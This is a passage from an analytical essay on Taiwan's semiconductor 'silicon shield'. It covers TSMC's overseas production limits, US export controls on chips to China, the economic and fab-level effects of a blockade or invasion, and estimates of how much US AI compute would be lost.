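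The legislature then tightened the law in April 2025, amending Article 22 of the Act for Industrial Innovation to require approval for certain overseas investments, including those that could harm national security or economic development, according to the Taipei Times. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reported that Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed the government would apply an "N-1" rule to TSMC's American production. The rule limits fabs abroad to the process one generation behind Taiwan's newest. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* describes a stricter "N-2" proposal, which would restore the two-generation gap.

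The legal force of these limits is less clear than the slogans suggest. Most of the 2025 amendments took effect that May, but the legislature let the cabinet decide when Article 22 would take effect, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported that after TSMC's announcement in July 2026, the cabinet promised to work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan.

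The choice between the two rules would affect when TSMC's second Arizona fab could open. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025 and plans to follow with its next major process, A14, in 2028. If 2 nm counts as the newest generation, the fab could open on time in 2027 under N-1, because its 3 nm process is one generation behind. Under N-2, it would have to wait until A14 is in production.

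But even a strict N-1 rule protects less than it seems to. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips brought in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, while the 3 nm and 5 nm generations brought in 61 percent. The rule would reserve 2 nm production for Taiwan but let production of older generations grow abroad. If the purpose is to keep other countries dependent on Taiwan, the number of wafers TSMC makes there matters more than keeping the newest process there.

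The US government is pushing in the other direction. When TSMC announced its plans in March 2025, President Trump said that investing in the United States would let the company avoid high tariffs. A newer Agreement on Reciprocal Trade commits the United States and Taiwan to closer economic ties. In January 2026 they also signed a joint statement on Pax Silica, an American initiative for secure chip supply chains. Taiwan takes part in the initiative but has not signed its main declaration.

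Taiwan and the United States describe their relationship differently. In November 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could not dominate technology on its own and needed Taiwan as a partner. The State Department, quoted in China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), responded by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and a democracy, then welcomed TSMC's extra $100 billion investment as a boost to chipmaking in America.

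### Export controls and what China would still lose

Kanapathy's 2023 testimony also discusses limits on chip technology sales to China. In 2019 and 2020, while he was on the National Security Council staff, the US government worked privately with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment, including extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to more logic-chip equipment and added comparable limits for memory chips. By the time he testified, Japan had matched these rules and the Netherlands was about to. Germany, whose companies make essential optical equipment, had given no sign that it would do the same.

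The October 2022 rules also covered advanced AI chips and parts for supercomputers. They applied to foreign companies that used certain American technology, through the foreign direct product rule, which Washington had first used against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Because TSMC's fabs contain American machines, the rule lets the United States restrict which Chinese customers TSMC may serve.

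Kanapathy supported the controls but criticized how officials applied them. He wrote that licensing decisions favored certain American companies, which he did not name, while restricting their foreign competitors. In his view, this had in effect given the favored companies "a U.S. government-enforced monopoly" on selling sensitive technology to China and damaged American credibility with the allies whose help Washington wanted. He agreed with American businesses that if Europe did not join in, European companies could take over the Chinese market and multinationals might move work out of American jurisdiction. Even so, he advised Washington to act alone when vital interests required it.

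He did not consider how the controls affect Taiwan's own deterrence. If the island's fabs stopped, China would lose the chips that it gets from Taiwan and cannot make or buy elsewhere. US controls on chipmaking equipment limit what China can make, so they prolong its dependence and strengthen the shield. US controls on chips weaken the shield, because they already deny China some of the chips that a war would cut off.

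The second kind became much tighter in November 2026. After new American rules took effect on the 19th, TSMC prepared to halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless customers obtained US licenses, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers of AI chips would mostly have to use 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. China has large capacity in older processes and could replace much of that supply itself, but its export factories would still need Taiwanese chips.

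Taiwan is moving somewhat reluctantly toward the American position. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Taiwan was considering its own curbs on these sales. It also reported that unauthorized exports of such chips were not a crime there, and that leaders in Taipei had expressed discomfort about restricting such a valuable industry. By November, the economics ministry planned to align its regulations with the US foreign direct product rule under the new trade agreement, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). Taipei would give up some of its leverage over China in exchange for closer ties with the United States.

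Some arguments favor export controls even if they weaken deterrence. At the 2023 hearing, Veerle Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies took China's concern about the controls as a sign that it cares about economic harm, at least for now. Kanapathy supported controls to preserve American military advantages, which contributes to deterrence by denial. Someone who doubts, as he does, that the loss of chips would stop an invasion gives up little by cutting off chips early to slow China's military progress. The controls are harder to justify for McKinney, who wants the loss of TSMC to frighten Beijing. They should also worry anyone who believes, like Picarsic, that China might attack to deprive the United States of chips, because they widen the gap between what each side would lose.

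The export controls do less to weaken Kanapathy's 2024 argument about a blockade, which relies on foreign chip shortages that do not depend on TSMC's sales to Chinese customers. Those shortages would be smaller if the rest of the world could get more chips without Taiwan. If the Arizona plants can keep running through a blockade, the overseas expansion he welcomed in 2023 would therefore reduce the pressure from those shortages more than the export controls would.

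## 2025 and 2026: a blockade or invasion, and the chips US AI development needs

In January 2025 Kanapathy returned to the National Security Council as senior director for Asia. Beacon Global Strategies (2025), the consultancy he was leaving, said he would lead White House work on East Asian security and coordinate policy among government agencies.

Whether he still held the post in December 2026 is uncertain. The 21st Century China Center's undated profile gives it as his current title. In June 2026, Reuters' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026) described a reshuffle of the council's staff, and two of its sources expected more departures, but the article does not mention Kanapathy. Stanton's *Trump Asia trip* (2026) lists the officials traveling to Asia with President Trump in November. Kanapathy is not on the list, but it consists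 mainly of cabinet members and the president's personal aides, so his absence is only weak evidence that he had left.

The administration's policy is also poor evidence of Kanapathy's own views. According to Reuters, most of the council's staff have had no part in key decisions since Secretary of State Marco Rubio also became acting national security adviser in 2025. In November 2026 a senior official told reporters that "we do not negotiate American export controls", but Stanton does not identify the official. The treasury and commerce secretaries were also in a public dispute over restrictions on Megaspeed, a company at the center of a scandal involving Nvidia.

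### The cost to the world economy

Kanapathy's own statements about the economic stakes date from 2023, when he was out of government. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in written testimony, which he described as his personal views, that a conflict over Taiwan would "plunge the world economy into depression" because global electronics depend on the island. He credited American diplomats with making allies aware of this. At the hearing he added that even a blockade would do massive economic harm.

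His estimate of more than $2 trillion a year comes from a 2022 study by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, which added up the economic activity that a blockade would put at risk. The largest part was up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue at companies that build Taiwanese chips into their products. The total leaves out sanctions and most knock-on effects, such as layoffs and financial panic, so the real disruption could be much larger. But revenue overstates the loss to GDP, because it includes the cost of parts and materials that companies would no longer buy.

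In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated the first-year cost of a war at about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world GDP, and the cost of a blockade at about 5 percent. This estimate was broader, combining the loss of chips with damage to other trade and to financial markets. Kanapathy's word "depression" fits Bloomberg's war scenario better than the study he cited, because a loss of $2 trillion would be about 2 percent of the 2022 world economy of about $100 trillion, less than the fall in world output in 2020.

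In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses about 17 percent of its GDP and the United States about 7 percent. This counts against Picarsic's view that Beijing sees America as the more vulnerable side when it comes to the economy as a whole, but not when it comes to AI chips.

### How a blockade would stop the fabs

In June 2026 President Lai Ching-te ordered stronger maritime resilience after a Chinese quarantine drill, according to a headline carried with Focus Taiwan's *Speaker Han meets with Pentagon, White House officials* (2026). The fabs depend on shipping because the fuel that powers them arrives by sea, even though finished chips are light enough to leave by plane.

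Electricity is probably the first serious problem. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates more than 40 percent of its power from natural gas, which is hard to store in bulk. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2025), a CSIS study based on blockade wargames, found that the island's gas would run out in about ten days. Coal and oil would last longer, and the government could ration power and give the fabs priority, but it would have to justify that choice to households without electricity.

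A fab can't easily run at half power, because its pumps, air filters and cooling systems have to work continuously. A sudden outage can also ruin the wafers being processed. A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the fab, so if a short blockade caused an outage that destroyed the work in progress, the first replacement chips would not appear until about three months after production restarted.

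A fab could hold weeks or months of some chemicals, but it needs every material for every wafer, so production would stop when the first one ran out. Machines also break down, and some repairs require spare parts or specialists from abroad.

Kanapathy's 2024 plan for an airlift would help with part of this. Planes could carry chips out and bring back spare parts, engineers and small quantities of chemicals, but not enough fuel to run a power grid. His proposal to power the fabs with small nuclear reactors addresses that weakness, but Taiwan would have to build the reactors before a crisis. Until then, his strategy of rewarding friendly governments with chips works best in a partial blockade that lets fuel ships through, or during the first weeks of a full one.

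### Why an invasion would do more lasting damage

A blockade would leave the fabs' buildings, machines and staff in place, but an invasion could destroy all three. Lithography machines position wafers to within a few nanometers, so nearby explosions could disable them even if the fab isn't hit.

Even if China captured the fabs intact, it could not simply restart them. Sacks and McCallion expect the fabs to fail without foreign suppliers. Much of the knowledge needed to keep the share of working chips high is also in the heads of TSMC's engineers, who constantly adjust hundreds of process steps. They might flee or refuse to work for the occupiers.

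Captured fabs would also lose most of their customers. Nvidia and Apple would not send their designs to a factory under Chinese occupation, and their governments would forbid it. China could substitute its own chip designs, but engineers would have to adapt them to TSMC's processes. China would also need high-bandwidth memory to make modern AI accelerators.

McKinney may still be right that Chinese engineers could eventually get some lines working, especially older ones that depend less on ASML's newest machines. But that would take years, with uncertain results, so Beijing would not have a working TSMC at the end of a war.

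### What the United States could make without Taiwan

Kanapathy's warnings are about electronics in general. His 2023 testimony mentions AI chips only when describing American export controls. The conclusions about AI that follow come from industry data and simple arithmetic, not from Kanapathy.

US AI development depends heavily on Taiwan, but the dependence is hard to express as a single percentage. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, but that figure excludes packaging, and even a processor made elsewhere can depend on Taiwan for that step. The French think tank Ifri (2026) reports that American technology companies have also expanded their investments in Taiwan's chip, AI and cloud industries, and argues that this ties American competitiveness to the island.

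The supply of AI processors might fall by less than 90 percent. The largest AI chip companies used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. If fabs outside Taiwan make about 10 percent of that production, they could in principle have supplied most of what those companies needed, provided phones and personal computers got almost nothing. This calculation is generous because it treats all advanced processes as interchangeable and uses AI companies' needs in 2025, which have since grown.

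Packaging would be a tighter limit. By TrendForce's estimates, companies other than TSMC have 30 to 40 percent of CoWoS-type capacity in 2026, but some of their plants are also in Taiwan. In June 2026, TSMC and the packaging company Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in the United States, according to another headline carried with Focus Taiwan's report, but the agreement will help only once that capacity exists.

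Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives, but Nvidia could not give either company the same design files it sends TSMC. Each foundry has its own transistors and design rules, so engineers have to rework and test the design, which commonly takes a year or more. Samsung's foundry revenue is also less than a tenth of TSMC's, which suggests that demand would far exceed its capacity. Companies that had already prepared a second version of a chip for Samsung or Intel would have a large advantage.

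New fabs would take longer. TSMC's second Arizona plant is already built but is not due to reach volume production until 2027. If an invasion destroyed Taiwan's fabs, restoring the lost output would take years, partly because every company rebuilding capacity would be competing for ASML's lithography machines.

### How much compute would be missing

Existing data centers would keep running, because installed chips need nothing from Taiwan. But most growth would stop, and so would the replacement of failed chips.

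If US companies planned to triple their compute over the next year, but no new chips arrived and 5 percent of their installed chips failed, they would end the year with 5 percent less compute than they started with. That would be about 32 percent (0.95/3) of what they had planned for. If they had planned to triple their compute again in a second year, but the cutoff continued and 5 percent of the remaining chips failed, they would have about 10 percent (0.95²/9) of the planned amount.

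Both the tripling and the failure rate are assumptions. The growth rate matters far more. Some chips would also still arrive, from stocks or from plants outside Taiwan. If g is the planned growth factor and m is the share of planned deliveries that arrives anyway, then:

Share of planned compute = (0.95 + m(g − 0.95))/g

The term g − 0.95 is the total amount of new compute the companies had planned to install, including replacements for failed chips.

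| Planned growth in a year | No deliveries | 10% of deliveries | 30% of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| Tripling | 32% | 39% | 52% |
| Quadrupling | 24% | 31% | 47% |

The 30 percent column is optimistic, because it assumes that all packaging capacity outside TSMC keeps working and has enough processors to package. Stocks of finished chips outside Taiwan would help only modestly. If companies planned to triple their compute through equal monthly deliveries, each month's worth of stock would add about 6 percentage points to the result.

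A shorter crisis could also do considerable damage. If a blockade stopped the fabs for three months and ruined the wafers inside them, deliveries might not resume for another three months. With compute on course to triple in a year, companies would then have about 56 percent of the planned amount six months after the blockade began.

AI progress might not slow by the same proportion, because researchers could still improve algorithms and companies could move chips from serving customers to training new models. Moving chips would mean limiting a paid service or raising its price. Companies with large data centers already running would gain an advantage over newer competitors, whose half-built data centers might stand empty.

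China's AI developers would lose less of their direct supply than American developers would. American controls already deny them most of the best chips made in Taiwan, and China's own fabs could continue producing inferior ones. China would remain behind at first, but its compute could keep growing while American compute barely grew. For AI alone, this supports Picarsic's claim that Beijing could see an advantage in disruption. But disruption would also bring the much larger economic losses in Bloomberg's estimate, and Kanapathy's view that Beijing would decide on political grounds gives no reason to think that AI would be decisive.
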